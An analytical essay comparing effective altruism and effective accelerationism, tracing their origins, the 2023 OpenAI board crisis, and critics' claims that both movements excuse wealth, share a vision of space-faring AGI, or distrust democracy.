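# Effective altruism and effective accelerationism compared: the claim that rival movements share a pursuit of wealth and a distrust of democracy

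## The two movements and their quarrel over AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophical and social movement that began around 2009 to 2012. Its members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and then act on the result. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a looser movement, first named online in May 2022. Its followers want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible, with markets rather than governments in charge. Journalists usually present the two as enemies, because many effective altruists fear that advanced AI may end humanity, while accelerationists see that fear as the main obstacle to a much better future. From November 2023, however, some critics argued that the movements are closely related, and that both excuse the making of fortunes and leave the public out of decisions about AI.

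### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

The philosophical root of effective altruism is "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that someone who would save a drowning child nearby has the same reason to save a child dying ten thousand miles away, because distance makes no moral difference. Two younger philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, built a movement on this idea. One of its early organisations, Giving What We Can, asked people to pledge part of their income to charity, and another, 80,000 Hours, gave career advice. In 2011 the two organisations formed an umbrella body and chose its name, the Centre for Effective Altruism, by vote.

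Effective altruists count everyone's well-being equally, and they compare whole causes as well as the charities within them. They usually judge a cause by its importance (the good that would come of solving the problem), its tractability (the share of the problem that extra money or work would solve) and its neglectedness (how little other people already do about it). For years this reasoning led them to three main causes: global poverty, animal welfare (especially ending factory farming) and the long-term future.

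The last of these came to overshadow the others among the movement's leaders. Longtermism, which many but not all effective altruists hold, is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Émile Torres, a philosopher who left the same intellectual circles and became one of their fiercest critics, reconstructed the reasoning in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (December 2023). If humanity survives the next century or so, it will probably spread into space, which will stay habitable for trillions of years. Most of the people who could ever exist would then live in the far future. So anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should consider how present actions affect those future people, including whether they exist at all. By this reasoning, an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent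 loss of humanity's potential, outweighs almost everything else.

Longtermists expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, either to bring about that vast future or to prevent it. They think the outcome depends on whether its builders can "align" it, or make it pursue the goals people want it to. According to Torres, longtermists see a race between research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safe, with safety well behind. They therefore want to slow capabilities research, by a pause or even a ban, and to have governments regulate the companies that do it.

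The worry about AI predates the argument based on the number of future people. In *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces it to the rationalists, an internet community devoted to logical thought and the correction of mental biases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, began to concentrate on the dangers of AI in 2005, before effective altruism had a name. Rationalists and charity-minded altruists then gradually came together, which gave the older worry a new justification and new donors.

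Torres also warns against equating the whole movement with fear of AI. Plenty of effective altruists care mainly about poverty or animals and take little interest in AGI, so "longtermists" would be a more accurate name for one side of the quarrel. The caution carries some weight because Torres is a critic of the movement. A charge that fits the longtermists may not apply to someone who gives a tenth of their salary to fight disease in poor countries.

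By 2023 worry about the dangers of AI had spread well beyond either community. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". By then accelerationists were already organising against this worry.

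### Effective accelerationism

Four authors launched e/acc in a May 2022 newsletter, under the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. The name combines "effective altruism" with "accelerationism", an older school of thought about capitalism and technology. Asparouhova, who writes sympathetically about the movement, calls the name "a jab against EA". Beff Jezos, the best known of the four, has admitted the announcement was partly a joke.

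In December 2023 Forbes used voice recordings to identify Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, a company that designs AI hardware. Verdon described the movement later that month in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He said he had opened the anonymous account to try out ideas freely. Pessimism about technology seemed to him at the time to be spreading like an infection, and he wanted to spread optimism in the same way.

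Beff Jezos and bayeslord set out the physics behind effective accelerationism in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They begin with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life arose, which holds that matter receiving a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of the energy and gives it off as heat. The theory draws on the Crooks theorem, a result in statistical physics that compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it runs exactly backwards. If the process produces entropy (roughly, disorder) of ΔS, the ratio of the two chances is e^(ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a lot of heat therefore almost never reverses.

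Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become better at capturing energy and turning it into entropy. In their account, life spreads because it does this well, and intelligence helps living things find new sources of energy. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism, which shifts resources towards the useful ones, is a kind of intelligence. They see a civilisation spread among the stars, whose minds need not be biological, as a later stage of the same process. They therefore describe accelerating as following the "will of the universe".

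Several steps in this argument are weak. The Crooks theorem implies that heat-producing processes are hard to undo, but it does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they dissipate. England's theory remains contested, and Torres points out that England does not extend it to companies or markets. Even sound physics would not settle what anyone ought to do. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* illustrated this by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

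Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. But a law that nobody can disobey hardly needs a movement to support it. Verdon partly answers this objection with "hyperstition", his word for a belief that helps to make itself true. On this view, people who expect decline bring it about, while those who expect growth build things. This is a reasonable point about morale, but it doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

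Jezos and bayeslord use biology to connect their physics to policy. They draw on a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, by which the speed at which a population's average fitness rises depends on how much fitness varies within it, so a population without variety cannot adapt. They treat businesses and technologies as such a population and argue that regulation slows adaptation by reducing variety. They add that regulators rely on simple models of a system too chaotic for anyone to steer, and that even total surveillance would not fix this. Here they contrast themselves with the "anti-AGI factions of EA", a phrase that leaves the rest of effective altruism out of the dispute.

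The movement measures progress by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they command. Verdon told Fridman that a Type I civilisation produces as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, a Type II civilisation harnesses the sun's entire output, and a Type III civilisation does the same for a galaxy. A founding post sets four goals that accompany moving up the scale: more energy (at first from nuclear fission), growing populations and economies, AGI, and travel to other planets and stars.

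Verdon presents the choice of measure as his main difference with effective altruists. He told Lex Fridman that both movements try to do good but optimise different things. He thinks effective altruists add up pleasure and subtract pain, and that this leads them astray, either into worrying about the suffering of farmed shrimp or towards a world of people who scroll happily through TikTok while civilisation decays. He prefers to measure energy, which he considers objective and hard to fake. But energy may not measure anything worth having. In 2022 he and bayeslord wrote of converting energy into "utility", which is no easier to observe than pleasure. He also rejects the altruists' most basic practice, giving to charity. Mother Jones quotes a post in which he called it "a waste", since a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a corporation does.

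Few people who put "e/acc" beside their names online had endorsed all of this. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, answered a critic by saying that he was a moderate Democrat and that e/acc was a nonpartisan wish for "human abundance". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a post by a veteran of the older accelerationist scene, recounts the exchange with some amusement. The founders do not reject all work on safety either. Asparouhova quotes bayeslord's complaint about people who claim that e/acc opposes alignment research. He regards such research as valuable engineering, but objects to basing policy on fear and to people who use fear to gain power. The dispute about AI is narrower than the slogans suggest. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", and most accelerationists believe that if there were a danger,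 many competing AIs would contain it better than a government could.

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) brought the idea to a wide public on 16 October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. In it he said he believed in accelerationism, which he defined as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen had co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he could reach a larger audience than any pseudonymous newsletter. He wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". He believed that a campaign against technology had been running under various names for sixty years, and he listed "existential risk" first among those names. His "patron saints" include @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord.

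The manifesto took its mood and its list of enemies from e/acc, but it contains no thermodynamic argument and does not mention effective altruism by name. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, Andreessen was only formalising a position that many technology executives already held. He called his philosophy material, not political, and denied being a utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims in the Fortune article *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published the day after the manifesto.

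### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A month later, reporters described a crisis at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a battle between the two movements. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to build AGI for the benefit of all humanity. In 2019 it needed more money to build large AI systems, so it created a for-profit arm controlled by the non-profit's board. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and three directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

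Accelerationists immediately saw the dismissal as an attack by their opponents. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, a February 2024 report by Io Dodds in The Independent, collected their posts. Eight hours after the dismissal, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, announced a war and called the board's act the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". (Accelerationists use "doomer" and "decel", short for decelerationist, for people who want AI slowed.) Andreessen posted "E/acc!". Much of the press told a calmer version of the same story, in which cautious directors close to effective altruism had tried to stop an accelerationist chief executive and lost. Some effective altruists feared that the episode would hurt their reputation as badly as the 2022 collapse of FTX, their most famous donor's cryptocurrency exchange.

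Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, but it is disputed whether those ties explain what they did. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part. On this account, the directors believed that Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision, which also threatened more ordinary aims, such as keeping OpenAI's technology from worsening injustice. Workers had also accused Altman of dishonest and sometimes "psychologically abusive" behaviour. Altman denied ever trying to manipulate the board, though he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it, and said he would welcome an independent investigation.

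One unnamed source on the board's side is weak evidence, and the directors had reason to play down an unpopular motive after such a defeat. Still, the account fits the workers' complaints, and the simpler story is hard to square with Altman, who did not fully belong to either camp. He had spent 2023 warning politicians that AI might be an existential danger, and had told the US Senate that he wanted to work with government. He had also pushed hard to sell OpenAI's products and flirted in public with Verdon's ideas. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, concluded that competition between companies decides the major events in AI and that ideologies "don't really matter that much".

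The story of two opposing camps persisted despite these complications. In late December, Verdon told Fridman that effective altruists were "literally controlling the board of OpenAI", although the three directors whom the press had linked to the movement had left weeks earlier.

### Two meanings of "ideology"

Writers on both movements often call them ideologies, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. In its neutral sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs about how the world works and what people should do about it. In its critical sense, which owes most to Marx, it is a set of beliefs that serves the interests of those who hold it, typically by making what benefits them look good for everyone. The doctrine that kings rule by the will of God was an ideology in both senses, because it was a theory of authority that also served the interests of kings.

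Each side accuses the other of using its doctrine to excuse the pursuit of wealth. Verdon told Fridman that effective altruism began as a healthy community but became "the perfect cover" for acquiring power and capital. Hendrycks told Dodds that e/acc comforts researchers who earn enormous salaries by automating other people's jobs and who would like to think of themselves as heroes in a cosmic story. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, made the same accusation against both movements in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* (November 2023), where she called the two doctrines a "thin philosophical veneer" over the industry's old impulses.

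These critics don't need to show that anyone is lying. An engineer can sincerely believe that his start-up serves the universe, just as a king could sincerely believe in his divine right. A convenient belief can also be true. AGI could be as dangerous as longtermists fear, or as beneficial as accelerationists hope, no matter who profits from people thinking so. But critics do have to show that a doctrine benefits its rich followers, for instance by giving them permission or a good conscience they would otherwise have lacked. Showing that rich people like the doctrine isn't enough, because they like many things. If the doctrine also requires them to give up something they would rather keep, such as most of their money or the freedom to build what they please, critics have to explain that too.

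## Who made the comparison and what each version claims

Critics developed the comparison in the weeks after Altman's dismissal. On 21 November, the political scientist Henry Farrell described the crisis in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology* (2023) as a fight between a quasi-religious movement and an ordinary desire for money. He did not yet mention e/acc, but White's essay, published within days, compared the two movements directly. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow took up her argument on 27 November, and Torres and Farrell each published a comparison in December.

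All four thought the press had mistaken a narrow quarrel for the whole debate about AI, but they gave different accounts of what the two sides share. White says they mainly share an excuse, Torres says they share a picture of the future, and Farrell says they share a faith. In 2025 the journalist Karen Hao added that both sides want control. Evidence for one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

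### The justification claim

In Citation Needed, White wrote that effective altruists look for an impartial calculation to rank causes that are hard to compare, like preventing malaria, closing factory farms and hiring teachers for a local school. She argued that once people take the "messy, squishy, human part" out of a decision, they can justify almost anything as the most effective choice, such as taking a well-paid job with a weapons manufacturer because they mean to donate the salary. She found e/acc just as permissive, because if the benefits of technology outweigh every risk, anyone who speeds it up is doing right.

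She wrote that the philosophies coming out of Silicon Valley "all happen to align with their adherents becoming disgustingly wealthy". She asked where to find the former billionaires who had adopted some "effective -ism" and then found their own fortunes indefensible. In her view, the two doctrines serve mostly to justify what rich people have already chosen to do.

Her argument needs three premises:

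1. Each doctrine is so flexible that a follower can use it to justify almost any course of action.
2. Rich people in technology use it to justify making and keeping their fortunes.
3. They would have made much the same choices without it.

Therefore, each doctrine serves mainly to excuse what those people already wanted to do.

The first premise can't support the conclusion alone. A doctrine that could justify anything could justify giving a fortune away as easily as keeping it, so White also needs evidence of how rich followers behave. The third premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people would have done without the doctrine. Wealthy followers who gave up money or power because of the doctrine would count against this premise. White grants that some effective altruists donate a large part of their earnings and live modestly. She can reply that her target is the wealthy,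 but then her claim is about how some rich people use effective altruism, which is narrower than a claim about the movement.

Effective altruists who fear AI want to slow down some of the most profitable work in the world, which seems to conflict with the claim that they excuse profit. Doctorow offered an answer in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight*, using Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but makes them frightening. He argued that if software might soon wake up and enslave humanity, it must be very powerful, so investors will want to own it. White made the related argument that people who are worrying about extinction, or looking forward to a cure for every disease, give less attention to badly paid data workers and biased algorithms, and that the companies benefit from this.

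This account is plausible for a company that sells AI while warning about it, but it explains much less about a campaigner who sells nothing and wants the AI laboratories closed. Doctorow overreached when he wrote that "both sides plan to make money selling AI tools to corporations".

The sincerity of both movements is a weaker objection to White than it looks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Two warring visions of AI* (2024) quotes the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, who wrote that doomers and accelerationists both "sincerely believe" their proposals could affect countless people. But Farrell had already pointed out, in his post on OpenAI, that people are very good at believing what suits them, and at changing the belief when their interests change. He therefore thought it perhaps "too cynical" to call talk of existential risk a hustle, and would not have been surprised to learn that Altman was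 sincere.

Farrell later narrowed the point in a book review for Lawfare, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). A founder may struggle to understand a criticism when the next round of funding depends on not understanding it. Ordinary engineers and writers face less of this temptation, and Farrell thought the great majority of people in these circles were no more hypocritical than anyone else. If he is right, the justification claim fits founders and investors much better than the rank and file.

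White's essay does not accuse either movement of opposing democracy. She comes closest when she discusses Andreessen, who in her view fears losing control of an industry that legislators have begun to restrain. She accuses him of wanting to go back to a time when people admired founders and left them alone. She does not argue that opposing regulation is anti-democratic, though it can be in one sense, because voters' representatives use regulation to control business.

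### The common-vision claim

In Truthdig, Torres asked readers to imagine a five-by-five-foot map of ideologies, with effective altruism and accelerationism about an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms AI already causes. Torres called the disagreement between effective altruists and accelerationists a "family dispute" and their visions of the future "more or less identical".

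Torres acknowledges that the two sides differ over the danger of AGI, the role of government and what they want to maximise. Torres calls these differences "not trivial" but thinks the agreements, including those about politics, outweigh them. In Torres's view, most longtermists distrust the state nearly as much as accelerationists do, but make an exception for AGI and a few other dangerous technologies.

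Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Longtermists and accelerationists both hope for a vast civilisation in space whose members need not be biological.
2. Both expect AGI to be the way to reach it, if anything is.
3. Their disagreements about danger, the state and the final goal matter little beside these shared hopes.

Therefore, longtermism and e/acc are variants of one ideology.

The argument depends on the third premise. People can share a goal and still be right to treat a disagreement about the risk of extinction as the most important one they have, because it affects their decisions about how to pursue that goal. Torres can accept this, since relatives often fight bitterly. But Torres at one point calls the quarrels "mere family disputes", and the argument doesn't support the word "mere".

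The distances on the map also depend on what it measures. The two movements may well be an inch apart in their hopes for the next million years, but on what governments should do about AI laboratories next year, a longtermist who wants inspections is closer to many AI ethicists than to Andreessen. Doctorow had already used almost the same image in November, and he was more open about why the two look so close. He wrote that people far enough from a quarrel can hardly tell the parties apart. That is true, but it is a fact about the observer, since an atheist may see little difference between Lutherans and Catholics even though they fought long wars.

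The best evidence against the common-vision claim would be that one side regards the other's ideal future as a disaster. The claim would also be weaker if many longtermists cared about future people without wanting them to fill the galaxy. Torres says the claim covers only longtermists, not all of effective altruism.

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the wider family of movements TESCREAL, and Torres's basic argument had not changed by May 2026. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres said that quarrels within the family "can be vicious" but that its members "share most everything else".

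The science journalist Adam Becker changed the comparison in *More Everything Forever* (2025), which Farrell reviewed for Lawfare. Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation", which holds that if people align AI and avert the apocalypse, technology will solve everything else. He argues that this future is physically unrealistic, and that people who acknowledge physical limits can see the political choices they have. His targets come from both sides of the quarrel. Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025) lists both Andreessen and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose money supports much of effective altruism.

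Becker argues that the movements' shared vision is wrong, while Torres argued mainly that they share it. These claims need separate evidence. If humanity can never settle other galaxies, both movements are mistaken about the future, but that wouldn't show that they hold the same doctrine.

### The common-faith claim

Farrell thinks today's two camps descend from two reactions to a prediction the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made in 1993. Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years, that it would then improve itself, and that ordinary human history would end in what he called the Singularity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil turned the prediction into a promise of immortality, with 2045 as the date. Yudkowsky came to fear that the machines would destroy us.

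The Economist published Farrell's *AI's Big Rift is Like a Religious Schism* on 12 December 2023. In the version he reposted as *The Singularity is Nigh!*, one sect worships progress and the other, the rationalists, lives in "terror of godlike forces". Farrell called Andreessen's manifesto a Nicene Creed, the statement of belief many Christians recite in church, and counted 113 uses of "we believe" in it. He noted that e/acc describes itself as a "meta-religion". The essay does not mention effective altruism by name.

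Farrell's earlier post describes effective altruism as an offshoot of rationalism. That fits the part of the movement that worries about AI, but not the part that began with Singer's drowning child thought experiment. Farrell also conceded that most people who work on existential risk are probably not true believers. He thought a few would be enough, because the field's money and jobs mostly push newcomers in one direction.

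The common-faith argument has this form:

1. Both sides believe that people will soon build a superhuman intelligence that will save or destroy humanity.
2. They hold this belief on faith, because the evidence does not support it.
3. Their main disagreement is over whether to welcome or fear what is coming.

Therefore, the quarrel is a schism within a single quasi-religious movement.

Doctorow drew a similar conclusion but misdescribed the shared belief. He compared the two sides to Tweedledee and Tweedledum and wrote that both are certain an AI apocalypse is coming, but Verdon puts that risk at about zero. Both sides expect superintelligence and disagree about the apocalypse. Doctorow also quoted posts by the linguist Emily Bender, who saw billionaires paying to bring their childhood science fiction to life and philosophers dressing up "these same silly ideas" in impressive language. She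 linked the shared belief to the money, though she could have rejected both sides by showing only that the belief was silly. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later wrote a book against AI hype, *The AI Con* (2025).

History can't establish the second premise, because an idea may come from science fiction and still be true, as space travel shows. Hao tried to test it by questioning believers, and described the results in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*. She asked one enthusiastic researcher how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it might help the middle class, and then suggested cash payments. She asked which institutions would pay them, and found that his reasoning didn't hold up. She traced the confidence of those who expected disaster to a belief that human intelligence is entirely computational,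 so enough data and computing power must eventually reproduce it.

The first exchange exposes a gap in the researcher's thinking about how society would distribute wealth, but that gap has little to do with whether AGI is possible. The view that the brain is a kind of computer is contestable, but many scientists and philosophers defend it with arguments, so calling it faith is an exaggeration.

Hao went further in the same interview, saying there was "no scientific evidence that we can actually develop AGI". Farrell was more careful, writing in June 2025 that current methods probably wouldn't produce self-improving AGI soon and that most members of a leading AI association agreed. AI has progressed so far since then that this premise needs a new defence. People can now check the forecast that machines will do most intellectual work against what the newest systems do. The promises of immortality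 and of a civilisation spread across galaxies remain speculative, and the comparison with religion is much stronger for those promises.

Farrell ended his Economist essay with the British government's AI summit of November 2023, where existential risk and the promise of AI dominated the main programme. Rachel Coldicutt, a British writer on technology, was organising a separate meeting on communities, transparency and power, whose participants wanted AI to work for "eight billion people, not eight billionaires". Farrell wanted to hear from more of the eight billion, but he did not say that either sect wanted to abolish elections or keep decisions from elected governments.

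### The control claim

Two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described the debate as "a contest about control and power". Its factions were "doomsayers", "reformers" who worry about present harms, and "warriors" who talk about China and national security. Accelerationists were not among them. The essay largely favored the reformers, even though its title describes all three factions as craving power. The accusation needs more detail, because anyone who wants to change how society uses AI wants some power over it. The important question is whether they would share that power with the public.

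Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI based on about 300 interviews, describes years of conflict between "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Hao told Democracy Now! that both groups believe AGI is coming soon and therefore conclude that "they need to be the ones to control the technology and not ...".

The "therefore" in her statement covers a considerable gap. Hao supplied some of what is missing in another interview, with Justin Hendrix, in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025). The British Empire, she said, used to claim that it was better than the Dutch, and that it had to grow strong because worse empires were growing too. She thinks AI companies reason in the same way. Each presents itself as the only one with the "scientific and moral clarity" to lead people to heaven, while its rivals might send everyone to hell. With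 this addition, the argument becomes:

1. AGI is possible and will arrive soon.
2. Whoever builds it will largely decide whether it saves or ruins everyone.
3. Each side trusts itself to build it well and does not trust its rivals.

Therefore, each side concludes that it must control AI and not let the public share in that control.

Someone could accept all three premises and still want an elected government to own the technology or license whoever builds it. Hao therefore needs a further premise, that each side also distrusts the public or its representatives. Her evidence for this is mostly about how companies behave. They do not ask people what data to use or where to put data centres, and she said Meta entered New Mexico through a shell company called Greater Kudu LLC. This is good evidence that the companies keep the public out, but weaker evidence that a belief in AGI is the reason,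 because companies with no opinion about AGI also hide their plans from local residents.

"Democratize" can also mean either giving many people access to a technology or giving the public a say in decisions about it. Accelerationists who want companies to publish their most advanced models would widen access, but they may reduce the public's say, because no electorate can recall a model once a company has released it. Hao mostly means giving the public a say, and spoke of communities that control the land, water and data on which AI depends.

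Hao's claim is about boomers and doomers, chiefly people in or near the AI laboratories. It does not name effective altruism or e/acc, and it does not fit either movement's stated programme very well. Longtermists ask governments to regulate AI, and some want a ban on building AGI, which would leave nobody in control of it. Verdon wants many competing AIs so that no single group has control. To extend Hao's claim to the movements, a critic would have to show that these programmes are insincere, or that in practice they leave a few insiders in charge. Believers who worked to put AGI under real public control, and gave up some of their own influence to do so, would count against the claim.

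Other writers make the charge about democracy in weaker and stronger forms. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a weaker one, against the longtermist side alone. It argues that a focus on human extinction can seem neutral, since nobody favours extinction, and so lets people avoid "legitimate democratic questions" and difficult trade-offs. James O'Sullivan's version, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is closer to Hao's. He describes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it.

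Nathalie Maréchal makes the strongest charge in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026). She describes an "AI cult" whose ultimate aim is to automate away human labour and autonomy and "replace democracy" with the rule of a few billionaires over a permanent underclass. Hao treats the exclusion of the public as a consequence of what believers think about AGI, whereas Maréchal treats it as the goal. She is in effect accusing them of rejecting democracy as a form of government, which is much more serious than keeping quiet about a data centre. In *Engineering Dystopia* (November 2026), the podcast Let's Talk About Sects summarised her as saying that the AI industry's strange beliefs are central to a project to "dismantle liberal democracy".

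Maréchal joins two sets of ideas under the name "technofascism". One is the AI cult, which includes effective altruism as part of the TESCREAL bundle. The other is the Dark Enlightenment, which openly rejects democracy. Evidence that the Dark Enlightenment is hostile to democracy isn't automatically evidence that the AI cult is. Her main example is Elon Musk, whom she accuses of trying to buy elections. Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, but his conduct can't show what most longtermists want. To support her charge, she would need evidence of effective altruists whose doctrine leads them to prefer another system to democracy.

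### Where the claims come apart

None of the essays of late 2023 calls the two movements mirror images. That phrase is a summary, and it fits Torres's view especially poorly, because a mirror reverses what it reflects and Torres thinks the movements face the same way. The essays also don't accuse both movements of both pursuing wealth and distrusting democracy. White and Doctorow write about money. Hao and Maréchal bring in democracy, but Hao is writing about AI companies and the factions inside them, and Maréchal about billionaires. Anyone who combines these charges into one about effective altruism and e/acc is making a new claim, and has to show that each movement both pursues wealth and distrusts democracy.

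One of these claims can be true while another is false. A rich longtermist might give away nearly everything to bring about an interstellar civilisation, and an accelerationist might spend his savings on the same goal. They would share a vision, but neither would be using it to excuse a fortune. A banker who gives a little to fight malaria and tells himself that this justifies his bonus is using effective altruism as an excuse, but he may have no view about space or AGI.

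Belief in AGI is also separate from the vision. Someone may be certain, on no good evidence, that superintelligence is coming and want only to keep human life on Earth much as it is. If AGI does arrive soon, the belief in it will have been a good forecast, and Torres could still be right that the two movements want the same future. The wish for control doesn't depend on the vision or the faith. An official who cares only about military advantage or an executive who cares only about market share could want to keep AGI away from the public.

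Whether to treat the two movements as one also depends on the question being asked. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) studies how stories about the risks of AI shape governance and regulation. It separates believers in existential risk, accelerationists and critical scholars into three groups. This makes sense for a study of regulation, because a government that listens to Yudkowsky will pass very different laws from one that listens to Andreessen, however similar the two men's hopes for the distant future.

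Some of the claims conflict with each other. Farrell distinguished OpenAI from Scientology because Scientology's beliefs and business reinforce each other, while someone who truly fears AI has a reason not to sell it. To the extent that this fear motivated OpenAI's directors, which is disputed, they were not using their doctrine as an excuse for profit. Farrell expected the profit motive to prevail, and thought Altman was already stretching the ideology to fit the business. A faith can become an excuse in this way, but the difference between the two still matters at any given time.

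White's first premise, that the doctrine can justify nearly anything, also fits badly with Hao's conclusion that belief in AGI leads people to think they must be in charge. Such a doctrine would give its followers no more reason to control AI than to give it away. If the belief does have the effect Hao describes, critics can't also call it a cover for whatever its followers wanted anyway.

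## How alike the two pictures of the future are

Torres supports the common-vision claim mainly with quotations, so anyone can check it against the texts. The accelerationist quotations come from *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* and Verdon's interviews. The effective altruist ones come from two books by the movement's founders, Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. The texts have more in common than either movement likes to admit, though some of the similarities are weaker than the quotations suggest.

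### Space, growth and successors

The two pictures are most alike on settling space. MacAskill starts from the claims that "Future people count" and "There could be a lot of them." He illustrates the second with several pages of icons, each standing for a billion people. The Philosopher reports his estimate that the Earth's population over the next 500 million years would take 20,000 such pages. In a passage Torres quotes in Truthdig, MacAskill concludes that if future people are well enough off, a civilisation "twice as long or twice as large is twice as good", which gives "a moral case for space settlement". The founding goals of e/acc also include growing populations and travel to the stars.

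Not every effective altruist agrees with MacAskill about settling space. *The colonialism of William MacAskill's What We Owe the Future*, a post on the movement's discussion site, calls it "colonialism's greatest dream" and accuses him of reaching the conclusions he needed to justify it.

Both sides also fear stagnation. MacAskill warns that an end to technological progress "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse". He suggests that AGI could take over the work of researchers if the human population shrinks. Verdon writes that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", because a society that stands still will lose to one that adapts. Rupert Read, in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, objects that MacAskill calls any society without economic growth stagnant, which makes endless growth look like the only healthy condition. The same objection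 would apply to Verdon. Torres is right about this likeness, which today sets both movements against environmentalists who want rich economies to stop growing.

Torres corrects Verdon's view that longtermists are too attached to the human form. Ord wrote that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy". Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of existential risk, wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. Verdon and bayeslord go a little further, saying that consciousness will have to move into non-biological material to reach the stars, and that people will one day find attachment to the human form as quaint as the belief that the sun goes round the Earth.

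People can accept non-biological successors and still care who those successors are. Religion News Service quotes an early e/acc website's declaration of "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". The same article quotes Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, who calls Yudkowsky one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they have ever met. Hoping to survive in a computer with one's memories intact is different from being content for unrelated machines to replace humanity. Torres thinks either outcome would eliminate our species, and to a person who values human beings as they are now, the two hopes look much the same.

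Both sides say that consciousness matters most. Bostrom counts it as a catastrophe if machines replace biological minds and turn out not to be conscious. Verdon and a colleague call the loss of consciousness from the universe "the absolute worst outcome". Bostrom thinks people need to prevent this outcome, but Verdon trusts evolution to do it. The e/acc notes tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning very capable minds that feel nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them.

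Verdon's confidence has little basis. Nothing in thermodynamics implies that the ability to feel helps a machine capture energy, and if unfeeling machines were cheaper to run, competition would favour them. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, thinks the quarrel as a whole is likewise mainly about whether markets naturally steer AI towards good ends.

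### Wellbeing or energy

The stated goals differ. Accelerationists want civilisation to use as much energy as possible, while longtermists want as much "value" as possible, which Torres defines as the total amount of pleasurable experience. Torres plays down the difference by suggesting that using more energy might be the best way to create more value. Truthdig also cites an appendix in which Ord extends the Kardashev scale to a Type IV civilisation, which harnesses the energy of the whole universe. Such a civilisation would have about 4 × 10^46 watts, roughly 3 × 10^33 times the 12 trillion or so that humanity controls now. But calculating how much energy exists doesn't commit Ord to the goal of using it.

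A simple identity shows when the two goals would agree:

total wellbeing = energy used × average wellbeing that each unit of energy supports

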